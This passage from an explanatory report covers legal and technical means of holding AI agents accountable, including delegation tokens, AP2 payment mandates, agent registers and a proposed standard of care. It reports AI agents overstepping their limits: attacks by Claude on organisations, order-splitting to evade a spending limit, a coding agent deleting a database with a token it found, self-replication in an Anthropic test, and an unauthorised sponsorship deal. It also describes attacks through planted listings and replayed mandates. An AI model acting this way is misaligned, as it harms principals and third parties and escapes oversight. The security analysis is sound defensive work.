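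The European Commission may soon test how far its powers go. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, and would concern the Hugging Face break-in and attacks by Anthropic's Claude on three other organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for details, including whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing their replies.

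Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the case as the act's first enforcement test. Since 2 August the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their yearly sales. But the act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the companies might still have failed to assess risks properly during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers this. The dispute is about what the companies were doing, not where they are based. A regulator can also put pressure on a foreign company by threatening its access to a large market, which the stranger cannot do.

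### Fines that remain unpaid

A regulator can still have trouble collecting fines. Ireland's data protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, less than half of one per cent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). The regulator supervises several foreign technology groups, including Google, Meta and TikTok, because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The groups have plenty of money there, but a court has to confirm each fine before it becomes payable, so these figures are evidence of slow procedure rather than of assets out of reach.

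Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells a search service to police forces, is a harder target for regulators. France, Italy, Greece, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have fined it. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that the British case, which began with a fine in 2022, was before the Court of Appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026. Vlačihová, in *60 miliard tváří*, sees Clearview as a test of whether Europe can enforce its privacy law, and thinks the test is going badly so far.

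A company that appeals a fine may still pay it. But even if the British regulator wins, it may struggle to collect in the United States, where courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines. The 2019 convention would not help even if the United States ratified it, since it excludes administrative matters.

The regulator also ordered Clearview to delete data. The company argues that deleting it could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If so, the order matters far more to Clearview than the £7.5 million fine, although the regulator would still need a way to enforce it.

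### Proceeding against the ship

Maritime lawyers have long dealt with distant defendants. In many countries, a claimant can ask a court to arrest a ship in port. The owner then has to provide security for the claim or risk the court selling the ship to pay it. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats maritime law as a precedent for AI agents because it has held vessels liable even when their owners were distant, fragmented or unknown.

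That description fits some legal systems better than others. In Singapore, except in a few kinds of claim, such as collision damage, the claimant must usually show that somebody connected with the ship would be personally liable. Arresting the ship only makes that person's property available. The stranger may even have a real ship to arrest if the claim against the carrier is sound and the carrier owns a vessel that calls at Singapore.

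The bigger difficulty is that a copy of the sub-agent may be worth almost nothing and its operator can start another elsewhere within seconds, whereas a ship is worth a lot of money and can be in only one port at a time. Chaffer and colleagues note that an operator could redeploy an agent to shed its reputation and liabilities while keeping its abilities and money. They propose tying each agent to a digital identity that nobody can transfer. This could help the stranger find the agent again, but the stranger could not sell the identity to recover any money.

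A deposit would be a closer equivalent to the ship. Suppose the carrier had required any company whose AI agent could change bookings to keep €400,000 in a Singapore account for the benefit of customers who lost cargo space. The stranger could then have claimed against the account wherever the company was based. The carrier could also have prevented the problem by requiring proof that whoever cancelled a booking was entitled to do so.

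## Credentials that show authority before an agent acts

A credential would have given the carrier in Singapore and the Vietnamese supplier something to check before they acted on the sub-agent's messages. It relies on a digital signature made with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the secret key made the signature and that nobody has altered the credential since.

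### From a signed grant to a checked order

Websites already use a standard called *OAuth 2.0* to let one company's software act for a user on another company's site. For example, a traveller who wants a calendar service to read their flight times can approve the request on the airline's site. The airline then gives the calendar service a token that lets it read the itinerary but not change it. The calendar service never learns the traveller's password. A second standard, *OpenID Connect*, builds on OAuth 2.0 to let a company such as Google confirm a user's identity to other sites.

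South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose extending both standards to AI agents. Their framework uses three tokens:

- The *user's ID token* identifies the person, as in an ordinary login.
- The *agent-ID token* identifies the AI agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
- The *delegation token*, which the user signs, refers to the other two. It sets out what the agent may do, when its authority expires and where to check for revocation.

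The importer and the supplier could use these tokens as follows:

1. **Identify the principal.** An identity provider confirms that the person granting authority is the importer's purchasing director. Because the importer is a company, the supplier also needs evidence that she may act for it, such as an entry in the Dutch company register.
2. **Identify the agent.** The importer registers its purchasing agent with the provider, and the agent receives its own pair of keys.
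3. **Sign the grant.** The director signs a delegation token containing the limits.
4. **Present it.** The agent sends the tokens with each order and signs the order with its own key.
5. **Verify it.** The supplier's software checks the signatures and dates, and compares the order with the limits.
6. **Check for revocation.** The software asks the service named in the grant whether the grant is still in force.
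7. **Record the act.** Both companies keep the order, the grant and the result of each check.

The fifth and sixth steps involve a compromise. A supplier can verify a signed token instantly on its own computers, but this will not reveal a revocation. The supplier can get current information by asking the revocation service, but that adds a delay and another way for the process to fail. For the last step, Bucci and Lu want the record to include the authority for each act and the version of the policy that applied, because a list of acts alone would not show whether the agent had stayed within its limits.

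The agent-ID token can prevent mistakes unrelated to spending. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose AI agent logs into a telemedicine portal as if it were the doctor. The portal sends the agent a patient's full record, including a video assessment, but the agent can only read text. The agent recommends a diagnosis without using the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard warning at the end. If the token had shown that the agent could not process video, the portal could have asked a human to watch it.

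### The importer's grant in plain fields

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Principal | The importer, with its Dutch company number |
| Signed by | The purchasing director |
| Agent | The purchasing agent, identified by its public key |
| Deployer | The Irish company |
| Purpose | Buying components for the importer's factory |
| Limit per order | €20,000 |
| Limit per quarter | €200,000 |
| Expiry | The last day of month 24 |
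| Sub-delegation | None without the importer's signed approval |
| Revocation | The address of a service that reports whether the grant is in force |

The importer's original grant did not mention sub-agents. A form with a blank field would have made the importer decide.

The supplier's software rejects the sub-agent's €65,000 order because the amount is above the limit and the order is signed by an agent that the importer never approved. The software would also have rejected the two earlier oversized orders, so the supplier would have had no history of payments to rely on. The carrier could have refused the cancellation too, because the stranger had not signed it. But this protects the stranger only if the carrier checks credentials, and the stranger cannot make it do so.

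Suppose the purchasing agent responds to the refusal by sending four orders of €16,250 in one afternoon. All four pass, because each is below €20,000 and their total of €65,000 fits within the quarterly limit if the agent has spent no more than €135,000 that quarter. If the importer set the per-order limit so that a person would look at any large commitment to one supplier, the agent has defeated that purpose without breaking a rule. This can happen without any design to evade the limit, since software that has to obtain the parts and receives an error message giving the maximum order may simply send smaller orders.

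Bucci and Lu describe this gap between what a principal means and what a credential encodes as a persistent problem. The importer could narrow it by treating all orders to one supplier within 30 days as a single order. That would stop the split, but it would also block two unrelated orders of €15,000 in the same month.

The quarterly limit has a different weakness, because a signed statement is not updated as the agent spends money. Each supplier knows only what the agent has ordered from it. Somebody, perhaps the importer's bank or the revocation service, has to keep a running total, and every supplier has to check that total before accepting an order.

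### What is available in late 2026

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in 2025, is the agent payment system closest to the importer's grant. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) explains how AP2's second version, released in April 2026, lets an agent buy something while the user is away. The user first signs an *open mandate*, which contains limits and the agent's public key. Later, the agent fills a cart and the merchant signs the final checkout. The agent then signs a *closed mandate* for that purchase alone.

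The closed mandate includes a *hash* of the checkout, a short code calculated from the checkout's contents. If someone tries to use the mandate for a different cart, the codes do not match and the purchase fails. The merchant and the company that issues the payment credential each check the closed mandate against the open one. Signed receipts then record whether they accepted it.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* page lists limits on the amount, the total budget, the permitted sellers and repeated use. The importer could express its grant as eight open mandates, one for each quarter, with a maximum of €20,000 per purchase and a budget of €200,000. Such a mandate covers only purchases, so it would not have stopped the sub-agent from cancelling a cargo booking.

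AP2 is not yet in wide use. In July 2026, the *AP2* tracker page from Lumar, a software vendor, listed adoption as "early pilots", with no upward trend. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment to test.

Two other protocols handle communication. The Model Context Protocol connects AI agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol lets agents exchange messages. An agent can use either one to send an order without a signed grant, so the adoption of the Model Context Protocol by several large AI companies is poor evidence that anyone checks authority. Other products control agents inside a company, but an outside supplier normally can't see those controls. Blycha and colleagues describe examples such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which manages agents' identities, and an NVIDIA platform that can quarantine an agent trying to leave its sandbox.

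Formal standards are at an earlier stage. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry association behind passkeys, announced a working group on how AI agents prove whom they act for, with chairs from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI. A second group, with chairs from Mastercard and Visa, is writing specifications for purchases by agents. Its starting points were AP2, which Google donated, and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a way of recording what a user authorised. The alliance is a private body, so its specifications will bind only companies that adopt them or whose regulators require them.

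PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warned merchants in October not to wait for a single protocol to win, because none probably will. A month later, PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) described Visa and Mastercard as competing to control the rules for when an agent may pay a business invoice. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reported that rival AI companies are also cooperating on common protocols.

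Common protocols would not be enough without common definitions. Bucci and Lu point out that two organisations can read the same valid grant differently. For instance, the importer may intend its €20,000 limit to include tax and freight, while the supplier's software applies it only to the price of the parts.

### Attacks that leave the signature valid

Aviv and colleagues built their own version of AP2 with five arrangements of agents and tools, and catalogued 48 threats. They scored each threat from 0 to 10 by averaging a standard measure of severity with a measure of how much AI agents make the problem worse. They then reduced the result by 3% because nobody had yet seen the attacks in real use. Eight threats scored 7 or more in at least one arrangement, and the team demonstrated all eight in five attacks.

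One of the eight, which scored 7.2, happens before anybody signs the purchase. An attacker plants misleading information somewhere the agent will read it, such as a product listing. The agent then chooses the wrong item and signs a valid mandate for it. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) identified the same weakness in AP2's first version, which guaranteed that signatures were correct but not that the information behind a mandate was trustworthy.

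A *replay attack*, which reuses a mandate that has already served its purpose, scored 6.3 with a single agent. It scored 6.7 with several agents because they can present the same mandate at once. These scores are for systems without defences. They are good evidence that the attacks work, but they don't show how often a well-run payment company would suffer one.

*ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much money an agent can misdirect while holding only valid permissions. In its example, a company approves four payments of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units and an alternative recipient for each, but will allow at most one change of recipient. It then decides to change the recipient of the 12-unit payment. The payments fall due before the payment system can confirm this decision, and an attacker has taken control of the agent.

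| Limit on changes | Wrong payments the agent can make | Total misdirected |
|---|---|---|
| Changed payments may total 12 units | 12 to the old recipient, and 4 to each of three alternative recipients | 24 units |
| Only one payment may change | 12 to the old recipient, and 4 to one alternative recipient | 16 units |

The company cannot lower the first limit below 12, because the change it wants is worth 12. Counting changes works better, but 16 units remain at risk. The company approved in advance paying one alternative recipient 4 units and everyone else as originally planned, so the payment system cannot distinguish the attack from an ordinary change of plan. In general, if the company allows *q* changes that alter only the recipient, an agent can misdirect at most the sum of the 2*q* largest payments under the counting rule (or all the payments, if there are fewer than 2*q*).

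Zheng and colleagues tested the counting rule on batches of 16 to 64 payments, a quarter of which could change. The rule reduced the worst-case loss by about 16 to 17% with amounts adapted from an IBM simulator and by 10 to 13% with amounts adapted from a catalogue. With the catalogue's original sets of purchases and a single permitted change, it reduced the loss by only 2.7%. In a trial using software from MetaMask, a cryptocurrency wallet, the worst loss fell by about 14%, and all 37 legitimate plans still went through. They did not test AP2 itself, which has safeguards against overlapping mandates.

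These gains are modest, but the importer could use the same idea. A limit of one order per supplier per week would have blocked three of the four €16,250 orders that the limit on amounts let through. Some risk may always remain, because an agent that has to act before anyone can confirm the current instruction could act on an old one.

### A ledger instead of an identity provider

South and colleagues' framework depends on an identity provider that both companies trust. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the provider with a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain. The agent's owner signs a credential that gives the agent a particular permission for a set period. A program on the ledger carries out an action only if the signer owns the agent, the permission covers the action, the period is current and the ledger doesn't show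 that the credential has been revoked.

Large actions also have to wait. In the worked example, Alice's trading agent may spend up to $50,000 on a trade, but any trade above $10,000 waits for 64 blocks, or about 13 minutes. (A block is a batch of ledger entries, added every 12 seconds.) A revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. Alice revokes the agent's authority five blocks after it submits a $50,000 trade, so the revocation takes effect at block 25 and the trade fails. If she waited until block 50, the revocation might take effect too late. She therefore has roughly nine minutes to notice the trade and revoke the agent's authority, which is too short if she is asleep. The importer, which can usually wait for components, might prefer a delay of one working day.

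The design also tries to detect when an agent's model has changed. The owner records a hash of the model on the ledger, and the system monitors the agent for behaviour that does not match. Alice's agent normally responds in 200 milliseconds, with a tolerance of 45, so she receives an alert when its response time rises to 280. But a slow network could trigger the same alert, and the system would miss a replacement model that behaved like the original. Comparing the running model's hash with the recorded one would be more reliable, but that requires access to the running model, which a developer such as the importer's US supplier is unlikely to provide.

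Ramil and colleagues support their design with mathematical proofs and this example, but report no field test. For the importer, an identity provider would probably be easier to adopt because its staff and suppliers already use such services to log in. The ledger is more attractive to companies that share no provider, as may be true of a Dutch importer and a Vietnamese factory. Neither design ensures compensation. Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can prove who owns an agent but can't compel payment beyond money that the owner has locked up beforehand.

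### What a valid credential leaves open

A valid credential is strong evidence that somebody with the right key approved certain terms, but it doesn't establish that the approval has legal effect. The purchasing director may have signed the grant the day after the importer dismissed her, or she may never have had the power to approve €1.6 million of spending. A second credential could help. Bucci and Lu think *Verifiable Credentials*, a format from the web standards body W3C, are better suited to proving who someone is or what role they hold than to expressing permissions. A company register could issue one to each director and withdraw it when the director leaves.

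Informed consent is harder to prove. The director may have clicked "approve" on 40 pages of rules that software wrote from her one-sentence instruction. A signature on those rules is evidence that she accepted them, but not that she understood them.

The purpose of an order can be unlawful even if its amount is correct. If an agent spent €12,000 on parts that sanctions forbid the importer to buy, the supplier's check would succeed unless somebody had encoded the sanctions list. The check would also pass an order at twice the market price, because it tests only whether the agent is allowed to spend the money.

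### When a visible limit should defeat apparent authority

South and colleagues expect credentials to reduce the need for apparent authority, because a supplier could confirm an agent's actual authority instead. It is less clear how courts should treat a supplier that had the chance to check.

If the supplier read the grant and accepted a €65,000 order anyway, it should normally lose, because it could not reasonably have believed that the agent had authority to exceed the limit. The importer's own conduct might change that result. If the supplier queried the first oversized order and a manager then paid for it, the supplier could reasonably conclude that the importer made exceptions. An importer that wants its limit to hold should include a term saying that only a new signed grant can raise it, and should not pay invoices that exceed it.

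A supplier that never looked at the mandate has a better case for now, because AP2 is still at the pilot stage and a small factory is hardly careless for lacking the software to read one. But if the grant of authority came with the order in a form that anyone could open, a prudent supplier would have read it before making €65,000 of parts. The size of the order should matter too, since few people would expect a shop to check a grant of authority before selling a box of screws.

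Companies can settle the point by agreement. South and colleagues note that, under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, parties may agree on a security procedure for detecting errors. If one party skips the procedure and it would have caught the error, the other may be able to avoid the consequences. The importer and the supplier could agree to apply the same principle to a failure to check the agent's authority.

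The principle should also protect suppliers. A supplier that verified each of the four €16,250 orders ought to be able to enforce them, because the importer chose the limits and the supplier respected them. This protection should not apply if the supplier had reason to doubt the agent's authority. For example, if the supplier's software had rejected a €65,000 order from the same agent that morning, the supplier should have called the importer when it received four orders totaling exactly €65,000.

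### Privacy, stolen keys and broad grants

An identity provider that handles every check can learn where each agent shops and how often. South and colleagues suggest giving the agent a different pseudonym at each site, or using Verifiable Credentials, which let the holder reveal only the facts a particular seller needs.

The importer also needs to keep the agent's spending limit secret from suppliers. A supplier that knows the agent may spend €20,000 has less reason to offer a price of €14,000. The checking service could keep the limit hidden by answering only yes or no for each order. It should answer only for orders the agent has signed, or a supplier could discover the limit by asking about €19,000, then €20,000, then €21,000.

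Theft is a more serious objection, because a thief with the agent's key could place orders that pass every check. Many existing tokens are even easier to misuse because they work for anyone who holds them. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Bucci and Lu prefer tokens that work only with a particular key.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes tying that key to hardware, so that stealing a file is not enough to use it. Each signed action includes a number that must always increase, which helps a website detect a reused or copied signature. The signed action also records whether a human approved that specific action, and the grant can list actions that always need such approval. Hardware offers less protection if an attacker controls the agent, because the agent can still use the hardware to sign. The amount the attacker can then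 spend depends on the limits in the grant and on how soon somebody revokes it.

Those limits are often too loose because precise ones take time to write. South and colleagues propose having a language model turn a plain instruction into formal rules for the user to review. In their example, a user lets an agent edit the files for one project but keeps it out of the financial folders. The model lists the folders that each part of the instruction covers, and ordinary software enforces the list, so the agent cannot open the financial folders even if an attacker later tricks it.

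Converting instructions into rules works best for things a computer can list, such as folders, accounts and approved suppliers. An instruction to buy only what the factory needs is much harder to convert. The language model may also misread the instruction, and the user may miss the error in a long set of rules.

The importer could instead start with a limit of €5,000 and raise it whenever the agent has a good reason to spend more. Raising the limit takes an email and perhaps a day's delay, while setting it too high may lose the importer everything the agent can spend before somebody notices.

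## Registers of AI agents and those answerable for them

Only the people who receive a credential can read it. The supplier could have read the importer's signed grant when the order arrived, but nobody would have sent the stranger a copy. Anyone can consult a public register kept by an independent registrar. If the Singapore firm had entered its sub-agent on one, the stranger could have looked up who answers for the sub-agent. The importer could also have recorded the end of its own agent's authority in one place, where any supplier could check, even one the importer had never heard of.

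Whether the entry would affect a supplier who never checked the register depends on the law. Blycha and colleagues point out that a register gets its force from the law around it. For example, outsiders may rely on a company register to learn who the directors are, and in some countries an entry in the land register makes somebody the owner. A recorded withdrawal of an AI agent's authority might count as notice to everyone only if a legislature said so. Until then, a supplier that accepted the agent's order in good faith might still be able to enforce it.

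### Hadfield's case for legal infrastructure

Chaffer and colleagues credit Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, with first arguing that AI agents need legal infrastructure. She says agents are joining the economy with "effectively no rules of the road—indeed, no roads". She uses *legal infrastructure* to mean the rules, institutions and processes that produce and apply the law, as distinct from what the law requires. A ban on fraud, for instance, achieves little if victims can't find out whom to sue.

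People take much of this infrastructure for granted. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), which draws on Hadfield's work, lists birth registration, social security numbers and driving licences as examples, and finds no equivalent for AI agents. Company registration is a closer precedent. A company must register before it can trade, and registration gives victims somebody to pursue if the company causes harm, though it doesn't prevent the harm.

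Banking is another precedent. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) note that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They suggest asking more of an AI agent that opens an account, rents AI chips or makes biological materials than of one with a trivial task. But they expect that extending banks' "know your customer" checks to the whole economy would be onerous and hard to do uniformly, and they do not propose it.

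Neither precedent fits perfectly, because AI agents can split, copy themselves and merge. Companies also merge and split, but their registrars have days to record the change. Hadfield and her co-authors want an identity system that tracks which agents each agent came from and works whether an agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

### Three designs

The most detailed design is the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026. Under AULA, the person or company responsible for an AI agent registers it in the country where they are based, preferably before it first acts. The importer and the Irish company would have to settle which of them answers for the purchasing agent, because AULA does not allow an entry with unclear ownership.

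The public entry shows that the agent is registered, that an identified person is answerable for it and that nobody has revoked it, but it contains no names. The registrar knows the person's name and discloses it when the law allows. Contracts and spending limits stay in a separate private record.

AULA also turns those contracts and limits into *smart legal instruments*, which pair ordinary legal wording with a rule that software can check. The rule need not restate the wording. In one example, a contract requires an AI agent to act "as a good agent", and the paired rule makes it check in five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy. If nobody answers, it buys none. A court can still decide later what a good agent would have done. The importer could pair "buy only what the factory needs" with a rule that the agent check the stock list before every order.

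A program separate from the agent applies these rules before each act. It can allow the act, refuse it, refer it to a person or pass the question to the system that holds the private record. That system also sends revocations. A supplier that misses one may keep accepting the agent's credential until it expires.

The *distributed legal infrastructure* of Chaffer and colleagues builds on their non-transferable, "soulbound" digital identity, which links each agent to an accountable person and carries its mandate, compliance record and reputation. The design also includes machine-readable limits, decentralised arbitration and insurance. An agent's records and any rulings against it would follow it between platforms and countries.

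The third design came from an August 2026 workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and other organisations, and appeared in the online publication AI Frontiers. As Hadfield and colleagues describe it, an AI agent registers with a third party and receives a pseudonymous identifier that works like a car's number plate. An *agent profile* lists the models the agent uses, the tests they have undergone, the provider, the principal and what the agent may do. A neutral party can hold the sensitive parts in *escrow* and release them through a legal process if the agent causes harm.

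| | AULA | Distributed legal infrastructure | Agent profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers? | The person responsible for the agent | The agent holds its own identity, linked to an accountable person | The agent, which the registry ties to a person |
| What is recorded? | Status in public; contracts, limits and acts in private | Mandate, compliance record and reputation | Models, tests, provider, principal and permissions |
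| Who can see it? | Anyone can see the status; only the parties can see the rest | Those who check the agent's credentials | Businesses the agent permits; others through a legal process |
| What if an agent is unregistered? | Participating businesses refuse to deal with it | It cannot enter regulated or high-stakes settings | Each business decides for itself |

None of the three is a working public register yet. AULA is the furthest along, with simulations under way at a supercomputing centre, but Blycha and colleagues have no results yet. They still have to write the detailed specification for how an agent proves its authority to another company. They also acknowledge that their claims that AULA prevents certain failures are design claims, which need a formal specification and an account of possible attacks.

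The best evidence they cite comes from a simpler system that answered only single questions. Ben Kereopa-Yorke and Rodrigo Praino of Flinders University put a layer of fixed rules between users and four AI models that gave government advice. The rules improved every model across about 12,600 scored responses. This supports keeping rules outside the model, but the researchers excluded AI agents from their recommendations.

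Nobody has tested the whole arrangement. Chaffer and colleagues offer a framework rather than a product, but other developers have demonstrated AI agents that can prove they control a digital identity. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start creating agent profiles using existing and proposed standards, without a new law or government body.

Some of the people behind these designs have interests in them. The company Nooriam develops and maintains AULA's two protocols, and the AULA paper invites governments and businesses to confidential commercial discussions. The paper also advises organisations to refuse unregistered agents, which would increase demand for such protocols if they did so. Hadfield is a visiting researcher at Google, which develops AI agents. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers and directs its funder, the Center for AI Safety.

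### The importer's sub-agent on a register

If the Singapore firm had registered its sub-agent under AULA, the checking program would have refused the €65,000 order or referred it to a person, because an agent cannot pass on more authority than it has. The supplier's software could also have rejected the order if the supplier had taken part.

The cancelled booking is harder, because the program applies only written rules. A spending limit does not cover cancellations. A clause against changing other people's bookings would have worked, but nobody thought to include one. The firm could instead have included a general duty to act lawfully, but then a person or another AI model would have had to recognise that the cancellation broke it.

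Agent profiles would have let the carrier check whether the sub-agent had permission to cancel bookings. But the check is optional, and a carrier that handles thousands of cancellations a day might skip it. Under either design, the stranger could trace the sub-agent to the firm only if the carrier had recorded its identifier.

Under the soulbound design, the cancellation would stay on the sub-agent's record. The firm could not transfer that identity, but it might abandon the sub-agent and register a new one with a clean history. To prevent this, the register would also have to link the new agent to the firm's past. AULA's registrar could refuse anyone whose agents had lost their registration, though the firm's owners might form another company.

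None of this would compensate the stranger for the €400,000 loss. Blycha and colleagues accept that contracts between AULA's users do not settle what an outsider can recover, and they leave that question to ordinary law. They also describe a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach that comes closer to helping the stranger. It has three levels of registration, and the highest requires a surety bond, a guarantee that money will be available for claims. A €400,000 bond could have covered the loss even if the firm were insolvent, but the stranger would still need a valid legal claim.

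### Agents that nobody registers

Suppose a fraudster runs a copy of a freely available model on a rented server in a country with no register. The agent logs in to the carrier's website with a stolen password and cancels another booking. Even a carrier that admits only registered agents could block this one only if it noticed that the customer was an AI agent. It could make every customer prove they are human, but Hadfield and colleagues count that burden on ordinary people as a drawback of identity systems. A second check before any cancellation, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, might protect the booking better.

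Agents that copy themselves could make the problem worse. In an Anthropic test cited by Blycha and colleagues, a freely available model spread to all eight computers on a network in four of five trials, though the researchers had made the computers trivially easy to break into. Registration would not stop such copying. It would only make it harder for the copies to get money, data or computing power from businesses that refuse unregistered agents.

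AULA therefore becomes more useful as more people join. If half of all AI agents were registered and agents dealt with one another at random, only a quarter of dealings would involve two registered agents. At 90%, the figure would be 81%. Hadfield and colleagues warn that excluding unregistered agents from ordinary payments might push them towards cryptocurrencies, where there is less oversight and payments are harder to reverse.

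### Cost, privacy and control of the register

AULA would probably be the most expensive design to use, because somebody has to run the register and lawyers have to learn to write instruments that software can apply. Blycha and colleagues warn that poorly drafted instruments could do more harm than they prevent, and they have yet to measure how much delay the checks add. The importer might accept these drawbacks for an agent with up to €1.6 million to spend, but they make little sense for one that books restaurant tables. Optional agent profiles would be cheaper but would leave more agents unchecked.

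Leaving names off the public register protects users from casual searches, but the registrar still holds a list of who runs which agents. Anyone who stole it could learn a good deal about a company's business. Escrow can reduce this risk if different organisations hold different parts of the data, but someone harmed by an agent would then have to ask more organisations who runs it.

A registrar would also have considerable power over businesses. If every supplier refused unregistered agents and the registrar suspended the importer's agent by mistake, the importer's staff would have to place orders by hand, so the importer would need a quick way to appeal. Blycha and colleagues want the registrar to be independent of AI companies and to owe duties to a court or regulator. They leave open whether it must also be independent of the companies that hold the private records.

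Companies that run the internet's domain names are already competing for a similar role. Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben* describes about half a dozen proposals for listing AI agents in the domain name system, the internet's address book. Verisign made one proposal, and Identity Digital, which runs more than 34 million domains, made another. Both companies could gain if every agent needed a domain name. A rival proposal has no central registry and relies on signed requests and services that confirm who operates the agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, held a special session on the subject in July 2026 but has not yet formed a working group.

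### What governments require

None of the governments with the most developed plans yet requires ordinary AI agents to register. Estonia, whose plan has attracted the most attention, announced in June 2026 that it would be the first country to give AI agents identity numbers, so that people need not hand over their whole digital identity to software (Stan, 2026, *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*). A government spokesman cautioned that much work remained before Estonia could issue the first number (ABC Color, 2026, *Estonia planea crear identificaciones digitales para agentes de inteligencia artificial*). Ilves explains in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that the plan extends Estonia's existing system for delegating authority and does not give software new rights or legal personhood.

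By October the plan was narrower. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that only individuals would be able to register at first, with one agent each, so a company like the importer would have to wait. Authorities could use the shared register to check whom an agent acts for, but experts warned that it could create security risks and fail to meet its goals.

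Singapore is still considering what to do. On 4 November, MP Tin Pei Ling argued that AI agents must be identifiable and accountable (CNA's *Adjournment motion on national digital identity infrastructure for AI agents* (2026)). The government replied that it was developing safeguards and standards with industry and other countries, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?' Singapore working on safeguards as adoption grows* (2026). It is also exploring using domain names to track agents, the Singapore newspaper Tamil Murasu reported in November 2026. A draft law in Vietnam would give software an electronic identity linked to its owner.

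In the United States, Senator Mark Warner wants a federal registry of trusted AI agents, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026). New York's registration deadline of 1 January 2027 applies to large developers of advanced models, not to individual agents (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). The EU's AI Act will require providers to register certain high-risk systems in a public database. The importer's purchasing agent is probably not one of those systems, and the database would not identify each agent's principal anyway.

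### Recognising another country's register

Suppose the Netherlands and Vietnam each set up a register. Under AULA, the Vietnamese supplier's software could confirm that a Dutch entry was genuine by checking the Dutch registrar's signature. This check would not require a Vietnamese court to treat the entry as proof of the agent's authority, or show the supplier how carefully the Dutch registrar had verified the importer's identity.

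Countries would have to agree on both points. Otherwise operators could register wherever the checks were weakest, much as some shipowners choose a country with lenient rules. The EU's digital identity wallet is a partial model, designed to let a person or company present a verified statement of authority in any member state. If the EU extended the wallet to AI agents, it could cover the importer and the Irish company, but Singapore and Vietnam would still need separate agreements.

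## Changing the law of delegation while AI agents remain tools

A public register could give the stranger the Singapore firm's name, but to win compensation, the stranger would still have to show what the firm should have done differently. Courts and legislatures could make that easier without treating software as a person. They could set a standard for how companies build AI agents, treat an agent's design as evidence of its maker's fault, impose duties of loyalty on suppliers, or restrict which decisions anyone may delegate to software.

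### A standard of care for agent design

When an AI agent chooses its own route to a goal, the user did not pick the harmful step and the developer did not foresee it. Herbosch's answer is that the general type of harm is foreseeable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that this kind of argument can establish a duty of care, but doubts that it helps a court divide the blame among several parties. Yao therefore proposes a *Reasonable Agent Standard* with four requirements:

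- **Confirmation.** The agent describes a step and waits for approval if the step is irreversible, affects a third party, involves significant money or has legal consequences.
- **Openness about uncertainty.** The agent shows its sources and its confidence when somebody may rely on its advice.
- **Checks during the task.** The system periodically tests whether the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, for example by making permissions expire.
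- **Records.** The developer or deployer keeps logs of instructions, actions and approvals that nobody can secretly alter.

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already prompt the user for approval before they run certain commands. Those prompts guard against technical risks, and Yao wants similar ones when an agent reaches a legal boundary, such as making a large payment. A single permission at setup does little to control an agent that then works for months.

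A court can use the logs to find where the agent drifted from what the user delegated. It looks for a chain of recorded steps linking the user's goal to the harmful act. If the chain exists, the agent pursued an authorised goal by unauthorised means. Yao compares the user to the client of an independent contractor, who normally isn't liable for the contractor's methods, so responsibility moves to the developer or deployer. If there is no chain, the agent substituted a goal of its own. Yao compares this to an employee's "frolic", such as a delivery driver's trip to the beach, for which the employer normally isn't liable. The user is then not liable, and the developer is strictly liable for a design that allowed the drift.

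Yao applies the standard to four cases:

| What happened | Yao's classification | Who would probably be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A man asked an agent to arrange a talk or meetings at Davos, and it agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs while he slept | Authorised goal, unauthorised means | The developer, tool provider or deployer, if nothing limited spending; the user too, if he knowingly gave it blanket authority to pay |
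| Lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented | A person following an AI system's advice | The lawyers, if the system told them to verify its citations; perhaps the developer, if it presented them as genuine |
| A companion chatbot gradually began encouraging a vulnerable user to self-harm (a scenario based on lawsuits against Character.AI) | Drift | The developer |
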